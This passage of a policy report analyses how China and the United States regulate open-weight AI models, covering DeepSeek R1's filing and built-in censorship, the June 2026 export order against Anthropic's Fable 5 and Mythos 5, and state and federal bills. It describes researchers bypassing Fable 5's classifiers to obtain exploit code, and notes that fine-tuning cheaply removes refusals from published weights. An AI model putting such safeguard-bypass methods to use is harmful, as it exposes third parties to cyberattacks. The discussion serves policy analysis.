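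On the most natural reading, therefore, DeepSeek needed an assessment and a filing for its chatbot, but not for posting R1's weights. The standard for the chatbot could still affect the published weights. Its 90% pass mark applies to the model's own output, before any further processing, so a company has to train the model to give acceptable answers and cannot pass by putting a filter around an uncensored model. People who download the weights get the results of that training unless the company trains a different version for publication.

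### Building a public service on R1

A company that offers its own public chatbot based on R1 becomes a provider itself. It is responsible for the chatbot's answers, must handle complaints and label content, and needs a security assessment if the service can influence public opinion. Under the Measures, it cannot pass these duties back to DeepSeek.

If a model's provider has already filed, applications that use the model, through an API or otherwise, only have to register with a local CAC office instead of going through the full filing. By the end of 2024, 105 applications had registered this way, and 481 had by February 2026. A company that retrains R1 has less reason to rely on DeepSeek's filing, since its version may answer differently from the one DeepSeek tested. The Measures set no limit on how much a company may change a model before it has to file separately.

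In January 2025, TC260's standard also allowed a public service to use another company's foundation model only if that model had been filed. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* describes this as a ban on unregistered models. The rule applied to the company running the chatbot, but it also gave developers of open models a commercial reason to file, because Chinese businesses could not otherwise use their models in public products. This included foreign developers such as Meta, whose Llama models many Chinese laboratories had started from.

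The 2025 national standard no longer contains this condition. Geopolitechs called its removal the most significant change in the draft. A service built on an unfiled open model must still pass the output tests, and the Interim Measures still require the model to come from a lawful source.

Internal use is much less restricted. According to a March 2025 report cited by Meinhardt and colleagues, at least 72 local government agencies had put adapted DeepSeek models into their systems. The Interim Measures don't cover an agency that uses R1 only to help its staff draft documents, but they would probably cover a chatbot that answers residents' questions.

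The CAC's enforcement concentrates on products. According to the law firm 植德律师事务所, the CAC acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information in the first phase of a 2026 campaign against AI abuses.

### Political censorship in downloaded weights

Anyone who runs R1 on their own computer avoids whatever filters DeepSeek places around its chatbot, but researchers have found that much of the political censorship remains because it is in the weights.

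*R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. V3 censored 1,344 of them, or 13.4%. Forty-eight of these responses were a separate type of refusal, mostly about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

The difference suggests that DeepSeek added much of R1's censorship in later training. The researchers chose prompts that R1 had already failed to answer freely, so the figures do not measure how often either model censors political questions in general, and they make V3 look less censored by comparison. But if the two models had been trained to avoid the same subjects to the same degree, V3 should have censored far more than an eighth of the prompts.

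Censorship can also occur without a refusal. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two texts on the 99 topics with the most censored articles in a collection of Chinese censorship cases. On nearly all the topics, more of the keywords from the prompts appeared in the reasoning than in the answers. R1 would mention a sensitive subject, such as the Hong Kong protests or labour rights movements, in its reasoning and then leave it out of the answer.

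Keyword counts are an imperfect measure because reasoning is often longer than the answer that follows, so it tends to contain more keywords even on harmless topics. The comparison is more convincing when the answer omits the central subject of the question.

Users can reduce the censorship by fine-tuning the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes versions of R1 that other groups trained on factual answers to the suppressed questions. These versions refused fewer political questions and kept their ability to reason.

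Not everyone will modify R1 to remove its censorship. Meinhardt and colleagues report that many business users are not put off by possible censorship. It may matter little to a company that wants help with programming, but it matters more for a school or news service that uses R1 unmodified, because China's rules on political speech may then influence answers in countries where those rules have no legal force.

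### What Chinese officials say about open-model risks

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, covers risks missing from the filing tests. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, it classifies risks in more detail than the 2024 version and adds principles for grading their severity. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) reports that professional institutions, research organisations and leading companies helped the government write the framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in the framework about the abuse of open-source models and people losing control of AI.

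A year later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) described the problem with open models much as Western critics do. People can remove, weaken or get around the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy. The framework also criticized closed models because their developers design the safeguards alone, outsiders struggle to check them and users cannot adjust them.

Neither version is binding law. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that regulators can still use the framework as a standard when they judge a company. The interviewer adds that version 3.0 names prohibited conduct in downloading and using open models. Because the document is guidance, a regulator would still need a binding rule to punish that conduct.

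China's statutes do not fill this gap. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a new article on AI that commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing infrastructure, and calls for ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article does not treat open releases differently from closed ones. China was still drafting a general AI law in July 2026, when its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said it would speed up work on it.

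For now, developers largely decide for themselves whether a model is safe to publish. DeepSeek announced a policy for doing so on 3 December 2026. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes three levels:

- At L1, the model poses less risk than the strongest model in a reference group of open-weight models, and DeepSeek may publish it.
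- At L2, the model reaches or exceeds that level but stays below a reference group of frontier models. DeepSeek may publish it only if it meets additional conditions.
- At L3, DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless its internal records show a sufficient margin of safety.

The policy is supervised by an internal committee of at least seven people from management and the safety, legal, policy and technical teams. DeepSeek also commissioned the Chinese organisation Concordia AI to evaluate an earlier model, V4-Pro, and Concordia AI published the evaluation on 25 November.

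The policy covers dangers that the filing tests leave out, and it applies before publication. But it is voluntary, and L1 has the same weakness as NTIA's marginal-risk test, since the reference level can rise each time a stronger open model is released.

### State support for open models

The Chinese government supported open-source technology long before it began to worry about open weights. Its 2017 plan for developing AI promoted "open source" and "open" collaboration to combine the strengths of universities, companies and government. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" policy to spread AI throughout the economy and society. The policy encourages academic institutions to consider open-source contributions alongside publications when assessing researchers' work.

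Openness also serves Chinese diplomacy. The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and an action plan of July 2025 promote open-source AI as a way to give countries equal access to the technology. Meinhardt and colleagues see an implicit contrast with American export controls and closed models. They add that wide use of Chinese models on Chinese-run infrastructure would bring business and perhaps political influence.

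Much of the money goes to companies that use AI. A development zone in Beijing (北京经济技术开发区) offers "model vouchers" worth 100 million yuan a year, which cover half the cost of a contract up to 5 million yuan. The zone's guide, *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南*, requires applicants to use a model service filed with CAC, which gives developers another reason to file. Shanghai's economic and information technology commission subsidises rented computing power, the use of other companies' models and purchases of training data (上海市经济信息化委, 2026).

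Both programmes cover open and closed models, and they pay for API access as well as for models that a company installs on its own machines. Open-weight models are well suited to being installed this way, so their developers benefit. Meinhardt and colleagues found that the government has mainly created favourable conditions for open models rather than subsidising their developers directly, although some local governments now offer support specifically for open-source work. The favourable conditions include public research funding, computing infrastructure and an education system that has trained many engineers.

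### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Companies have their own reasons to release open models. Doing so earns their researchers credibility abroad and attracts developers who may later pay for related products. Alibaba can sell cloud computing to businesses that adopt Qwen. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the basis for its main language model, which could bring Alibaba more cloud customers in Southeast Asia. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business, so they work with large cloud providers and help clients install models on their own machines. Nobody yet knows how profitable these strategies will be.

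Competition also encourages companies to publish their models' weights. It is harder to charge for a closed model when a rival gives away one that is nearly as good. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest defenders of closed models, but in June 2025, five months after R1, Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models.

The shortage of advanced chips is probably another reason Chinese companies release their models' weights. Since October 2022, American export controls have limited the chips these companies can buy. A developer that cannot serve every user from its own data centres can still gain users by letting other companies run the model on theirs. But chip scarcity explains the efficiency of Chinese models better than their openness, because a design with few active parameters is just as useful to a company that keeps its weights private.

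The timing suggests that commercial motives mattered more than government direction in the decision to publish. The 2017 plan had been in place for years while Baidu kept its best models closed. DeepSeek appears to have had little or no direct state support before its success, and Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a government symposium only after V3 had attracted wide attention. The government still played an important part, because it helped train the engineers and did not stop companies from publishing. Meinhardt and colleagues similarly conclude that state support was a substantial cause but not the only one.

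Meinhardt and colleagues also warn that the government's tolerance of open models may not last. From late 2020 the government imposed tough new controls on Chinese technology platforms that it had allowed to grow, and some DeepSeek executives reportedly faced travel restrictions after R1 came out. A serious accident or security threat involving AI could lead officials to restrict open models quickly. In December 2025 Meinhardt and colleagues saw no sign that this was about to happen. Ten months later the government proposed export controls on some model weights.

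## The 2026 American order on two closed models and the exemption for open ones

The US government imposed export controls on two closed AI models four months before China proposed model export controls of its own. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without a licence. It dropped the requirement 18 days later. In August the White House completed a voluntary review process for new frontier models that exempts open-weight ones. The government had thus restricted models that Anthropic could still correct or withdraw, but exempted open-weight models from review even though nobody can recall them after release.

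### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

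Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and on the afternoon of Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. According to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026), Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

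Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. But it supported letting the government block unsafe models, provided that a law set out a fair and transparent process.

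Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and also allowed access for the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both Anthropic models, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was back online the next day.

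### The bypass and the repair

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. Several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the exploit demonstration. If that is right, the order cut off access to an ability already available in a model anyone could download. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but the Commerce Department's letter offered no technical evidence to check it against. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether open-weight models with similar capabilities remained unrestricted and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard.

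A better argument for the order than the report itself is that Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, so a broader bypass could have given the public hacking abilities that, by Anthropic's account, no other model had. Nobody had found such a bypass, but officials might reasonably have wanted a pause to check that none existed. That would not be a reason to apply the order only to foreigners, since an American criminal could have used the same technique.

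Anthropic ended the dispute partly by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But the classifier also flags more harmless programming work. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and considered both sets extraordinarily strong.

The company also promised to give government partners early access to future models and their safeguards, notify them of significant bypasses of those safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that he did not elaborate. Other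 developers are therefore left to guess what would lead to a similar order against them, or what would get it lifted.

### When using a model counts as an export

The letter relied on two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS tell a particular company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Such a notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, binds the recipient at once, without a new regulation.

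The Commerce Department treated giving a foreigner access to the model as an export, even though Anthropic had not sent its weights to anyone. It drew on the "deemed export" rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's country. But BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS the authority that the department assumed it already had when it sent the letter.

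Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also doubts the department's reading. Someone who uses Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights or code, and BIS wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not release it. The department could reply that a rival can collect enough answers to train a copy by distillation. The essay compares those answers to object code, the form of a program that computers run. An engineer can laboriously work out the source code from object code, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

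According to the same essay, access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology. Giving someone the weights is therefore the clearest case of an export. But the rules exclude published information, so they don't cover weights that the developer makes available to everyone.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the licence requirement a week later. Mayer Brown warned that the same reasoning could extend to any company that sells AI products through the cloud.

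### The voluntary review of new models

President Trump had ordered a more regular process ten days before the letter to Anthropic. His executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to design a review with AI developers. The departments were the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency.

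Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order does not mention open weights. It also states that the section on this review does not authorise a compulsory licence to develop, publish or release a model.

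Officials showed the finished framework to companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials asked for models that are nearly ready for launch, according to Fortune (2026). *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick lead the work together, with no single agency in charge.

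The executive order sets no consequence for a bad result. Formally, a developer could read the government's findings and release the model anyway, but this would be hard in practice. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that industry executives also think skipping the review would be risky, particularly if problems emerged later. The executives had just seen the Commerce Department take two models off the market in a single evening.

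Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal that the exemption covers open models made by US companies. Axios reported a broader exclusion of open models and a statement that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting them after release. The difference matters little, because a Chinese developer is unlikely to volunteer a model for inspection in Washington.

The exemption may not be permanent. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the review to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Nvidia and Meta, which both publish weights, attended, but most open-source developers were left out of the preview (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). By 9 September, a coalition from the left and right was asking the White House to release the text, but it had not done so as of 10 September, according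 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Why the order of checks looks backwards

Testing before release matters most for a model that its developer cannot fix afterwards. Anthropic fixed Fable 5 within three weeks of launch with a new classifier that reached every user at once. If Fable 5 had been downloadable, attackers could have kept the old version. They would also have had little need for the bypass, because they could have removed the model's refusals by fine-tuning it.

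Tech Brew suggests that open models are exempt partly because a safety review has little force if anyone can strip out the safeguards later. That is true of a review that tests safeguards, but the government could instead test what an attacker could do with the model once they are removed. Lawfare notes that officials clear a closed model partly because of its safeguards, so an equally capable open model might never pass such a test. That may be the right outcome for a highly capable model, but it explains why open-weight developers would not welcome the test.

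### Open models are behind, for now

Supporters of the exemption usually argue that closed models reach dangerous capabilities before open ones, so reviewing closed models gives the government early warning and gives defenders time to repair software before comparable open models appear. The June order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate these repairs.

Epoch AI's October estimate gives this defence some support, putting open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. But if that lag holds, they will reach the level of June's best publicly available models around the turn of the year. The lag therefore justifies reviewing open models later than closed ones, but not exempting them. The delay may also help defenders less than its length suggests, because GLM-5.3 can turn a published security fix into a working exploit before users install the fix.

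The phrase "state-of-the-art" makes the problem worse. If it means the best models at the time, the standard rises as better models are released, as the baseline does in NTIA's marginal-risk test. An open model that matched Mythos 5 in 2027 might then no longer qualify. The NSA could avoid this by fixing its classified threshold at a particular level of capability.

The lag also does not explain the treatment of Fable 5. If Anthropic's tests are correct, an open-weight model could already do everything described in the report that prompted the order.

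### Would a review discourage American releases?

The White House wants American companies to publish more weights, and according to Tech Brew this is probably the main reason for the exemption. Cairncross has said the administration is "extremely interested" in ways to build American open-source AI. A company that expects a month of delay, followed by pressure to hold its model back, might keep the weights private.

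A month is short compared with the roughly six months by which open-weight models already trail closed ones in cybersecurity. Government pressure to limit or delay launches is a more serious concern. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Ramkumar reported in August that the company had delayed its latest tools while officials completed the framework. An open-weight developer would have to withhold the weights entirely to limit a launch.

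But this defence is hard to combine with the previous one. If American open models are too far behind to be dangerous, few or none would count as covered models, so including them would delay almost nothing. Any that are close enough for the review to delay are also close enough to be worth testing. The undefined terms weaken this reply a little, because a developer that can't tell whether its model is covered may hesitate anyway. Publishing a clear threshold would deal with that problem better than a blanket exemption.

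Fortune reports that the exemption could also help American companies trying to catch up with the leaders. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wrote that a framework covering only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, according to TechCentral.ie.

### Legal protection for publishing

Publishing weights has stronger legal protection than selling access to a model. The export rules exclude published weights, and a ban on publication could face a First Amendment challenge on free-speech grounds. The Harvard essay traces the export exclusion to the same concern for free access to information.

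This is a good argument against forbidding a release, but the review is voluntary and doesn't forbid one. The government needs no special power to ask Nvidia or Meta for early access to a model, and either company could refuse. The legal difficulty would arise if Congress passed one of the bills that would make review compulsory. Legal doubt also did not stop the Commerce Department in June from requiring a licence for a kind of access that BIS had long said was not an export.

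None of the three defences justifies a permanent exemption. The lag is a reason to delay reviewing open models until one approaches a fixed level of danger, and the legal argument is a reason to keep the review voluntary. Neither is a reason to release the weights of a model at that level without testing it first.

The most capable open models are Chinese, so extending the review to American open models would still miss them. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings said the administration seems to fear an oligopoly of closed AI companies more than Chinese competition. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". He said restricting the use of those models in the United States is a separate fight over access and government purchasing.

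## American state laws and federal bills

The federal review of new models is voluntary and exempts open weights, so binding American rules on releasing a frontier model come from the states. As of December 2026, only California has such a law in force. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws apply to companies that publish weights. They mainly require disclosure, and none lets a state block a release. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would let the federal government block one.

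### SB 1047 and copies outside the developer's control

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the bill applied to all models of that size, whatever their potential for harm.

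Before training a model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it.

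An early draft of the shutdown duty seemed to cover every copy of a model, which would have made publishing weights nearly impossible. The final text covered only training and the copies the developer controlled. A company could therefore have published its weights without having to shut down copies that other people had downloaded.

The rules on modified models were a bigger problem for open-weight developers. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new model. Below either threshold, the result counted as a derivative of the original, and the original developer's duty of reasonable care extended to it. If a criminal had spent $50,000 removing a published model's refusals and then used it to attack a power grid, California's attorney general could have argued that the company that published the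 weights should have foreseen this.

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta, then the leading American publisher of open weights, wrote to lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses". Supporters replied that hardly any start-up spends $100 million on training and that reasonable care does not mean preventing every misuse. That answers the worry about small firms but not the one about derivatives. Developers know that fine-tuning can remove refusals cheaply, so a developer whose model was dangerous without its refusals would have struggled to show reasonable care if it published the weights. The bill never mentioned a ban on open release, but it could have worked as one for the most capable models. Whether that was a flaw depends on how dangerous such models are.

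Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, he was concerned about which models it covered. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a replacement, SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. It has been in force since January 2026. The law kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although he had objected to judging models by size. It also kept the requirements to publish safety documents, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists among its main duties.

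The legislature dropped the shutdown duty, the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, the yearly audit and the responsibility for other people's derivatives. It also lengthened the deadline for reporting an incident from 72 hours to 15 days and lowered the maximum fine. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused serious harm could have cost a developer 10% of what it spent on computing power for training, or $10 million if it spent $100 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

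SB 53 has no exemption for open models. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for uses that include modification and copying, which closely fits publishing weights. An open-weight developer that releases a frontier model must therefore publish a transparency report covering the model's intended uses and any conditions on them. A "large" developer, with annual revenue above $500 million including its affiliates, must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and publish a framework for managing them. The framework must explain how the company secures unreleased weights, so deliberately publishing weights is not a breach.

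Under SB 53, a large developer can decide how much risk is too much, but it must follow its own framework or face a fine. If a developer put release limits like DeepSeek's in its framework and then released open weights in breach of them, California could fine the company but could not get the weights back.

Open-source developers had more influence on the newer laws. In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) writes that they won changes to recent California bills while lawmakers kept their safety goals. He complains that lawmakers still tend to assume that one company controls how people use its product after release. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter that similarly asked for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions on open weights.

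### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same 10²⁶ threshold as California. New York originally defined a large developer by computing power, but an amendment replaced that test with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois also set its revenue threshold at $500 million.

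New York and Illinois both require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. In New York, the reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can also write detailed rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In Illinois, they go to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

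Incident reporting depends on a developer finding out what its model has done, but the publisher of an open-weight model may learn of an attack from the news and know nothing about the copy involved. Governor Kathy Hochul addressed this problem in her memo on signing the RAISE Act. The memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allows a developer to describe the limits of its knowledge when it reports on a model that an unaffiliated party has modified. This is the most direct acknowledgement of open-weight development in the three state regimes. The developer doesn't have to investigate strangers, but the state may learn very little from the report.

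Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois was the first state to require a yearly independent audit. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Auditors will check whether large developers follow their own safety protocols. The law firm Akerman compares the approach to securities law, because Illinois requires disclosure without deciding which models are good or bad.

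An audit is less useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one. If an auditor finds in November that a company skipped a biological-weapons test in March, the company can still run the test and restrict the model if it is closed. If the weights have been public since March, the finding can only affect the company's next release. An audit before publication would avoid this problem, but Illinois does not require one.

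### The three proposals in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each proposal would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. Their original version closely followed state laws. Large developers would publish safety frameworks and undergo yearly audits, and all frontier developers would publish a report when they deployed a new model, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). It went further than the states by letting the commerce secretary order a developer to suspend or restrict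 a model. It would also have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reports, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on LessWrong. Trahan's revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would carry out the checks, as they would under the FRONTIER Act.

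Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Maloy is the draft's only Republican backer. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the proposal would include civil penalties and due process, and would set a minimum that states may exceed.

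Neither that announcement nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison mentions an exemption or a separate procedure for open weights. Without one, publishing a model's weights would presumably need the same approval as selling access to the model.

### Approving a release that nobody can undo

If a licensing agency approved a closed model and later found a problem, it could order a repair or withdraw its approval. Anthropic, for example, repaired Fable 5 for all users within three weeks. Neither step would reach copies of open weights that people had already downloaded, so the agency would have to find any problem before release.

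Suppose that after testing there is still a 2% chance that a model has an undiscovered ability that would let attackers cause $100 million of damage a month. If the model is closed and its developer blocks the misuse after one month, the expected damage is 2% of $100 million, or $2 million. If the weights are public and the misuse lasts two years, the expected damage is $48 million. To bring that back down to $2 million, testing would have to reduce the chance of a missed ability to about 0.08%.

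That comparison probably overstates the difference. Defenders would fix some of the flaws within two years, and other developers might publish equally capable models. If such a model would have appeared six months later anyway, the release adds six months of damage, or $12 million. The agency would still need better evidence for the open model than for the closed one, and would have to test versions that someone had modified to stop refusing requests.

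Approval could be gradual. A developer might first offer the model as a service and publish the weights later, if monitoring found no serious problems. Z.ai did something like this with GLM-5.3. A licensing law could require this sequence for any model above a set level of capability. It would delay open-weight developers somewhat, but would give the agency evidence from real use while it could still stop the release of the weights.

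Emergency orders are a poor substitute, because they cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) similarly argues that once developers have lost control of the weights, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Under the SAFE AI Act, the emergency power would be the least useful measure against open weights, yet it would take effect almost immediately, while most other measures would start only after 18 months.

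The draft's liability rule raises the same difficulty as SB 1047. If a stranger fine-tunes a published model and the model then damages someone's systems, a court would have to decide whether the damage was still an action of the original developer's model. If it was, publishing weights would become very risky for American companies. If it was not, a developer could escape much of its liability by publishing. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights, which would legally protect developers who meet set conditions. Its value would depend on those conditions, and a sensible one would be testing a model with its safeguards removed.

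None of the three proposals is close to becoming law, and sponsors will have to reintroduce unfinished bills when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Another discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). California is returning to ideas from SB 1047. On 7 December, its lawmakers introduced bills that include emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI and a temporary moratorium on self-improving systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

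### One model, three developers

Suppose three developers each spend $150 million training the same model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, then publish its weights on Hugging Face. The first is an American company with billions in revenue. The second is an American start-up with many investors but only $20 million in revenue. The third is a laboratory inside a large Chinese technology group, with no office or staff in the United States.

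| Text | Large US company | US start-up | Chinese laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, audit; no release at unreasonable risk | The same, since there was no revenue test | The same on paper |
| SB 53 | Framework, risk summaries, transparency report; incidents within 15 days | Basic transparency report; incidents within 15 days | Same as the large US company on paper |
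| RAISE Act | Similar duties; incidents within 72 hours | Fewer duties; incidents within 72 hours | Same as the large US company on paper |
| SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Fewer duties, no audit | Same as the large US company on paper |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Framework, audit, registration; possible emergency orders | Report on release; possible emergency orders | Duties on paper; orders hard to enforce |
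| MONITOR Act | Approval before release if the model qualifies | Approval before release if the model qualifies | Approval hard to enforce before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government tests, possible block, liability | The same if the model qualifies | No practical way to place evaluators in the company |

The state laws place fewer duties on the start-up, although its model is just as dangerous. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the states apply a revenue test only to large developers, so smaller ones keep some basic duties. The draft Great American AI Act would remove even those duties for the start-up, because it covers only developers with revenue above $50 million. A revenue test makes sense for paperwork, which is expensive for a small firm, but less sense for a decision about publishing weights, since the harm depends on the model and not on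 its developer's sales.

Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to people in those states. Pozza and colleagues note that New York's law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" there. A downloaded copy of a Chinese laboratory's model running in a Manhattan office could fit that description, in which case the laboratory would need a safety framework under New York law.

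That duty would be hard to enforce. A court would first have to accept that posting a file for the whole world gives New York authority over a company in Hangzhou or Beijing. The state would then need assets to collect from, and the laboratory in this example has none in the United States. A state would have more leverage over Alibaba, which has an American cloud business. Even then, the penalty would be small. IAPP's *A view from DC* puts the state caps at $1 million to $3 million, at most a fiftieth of what this model cost to train.

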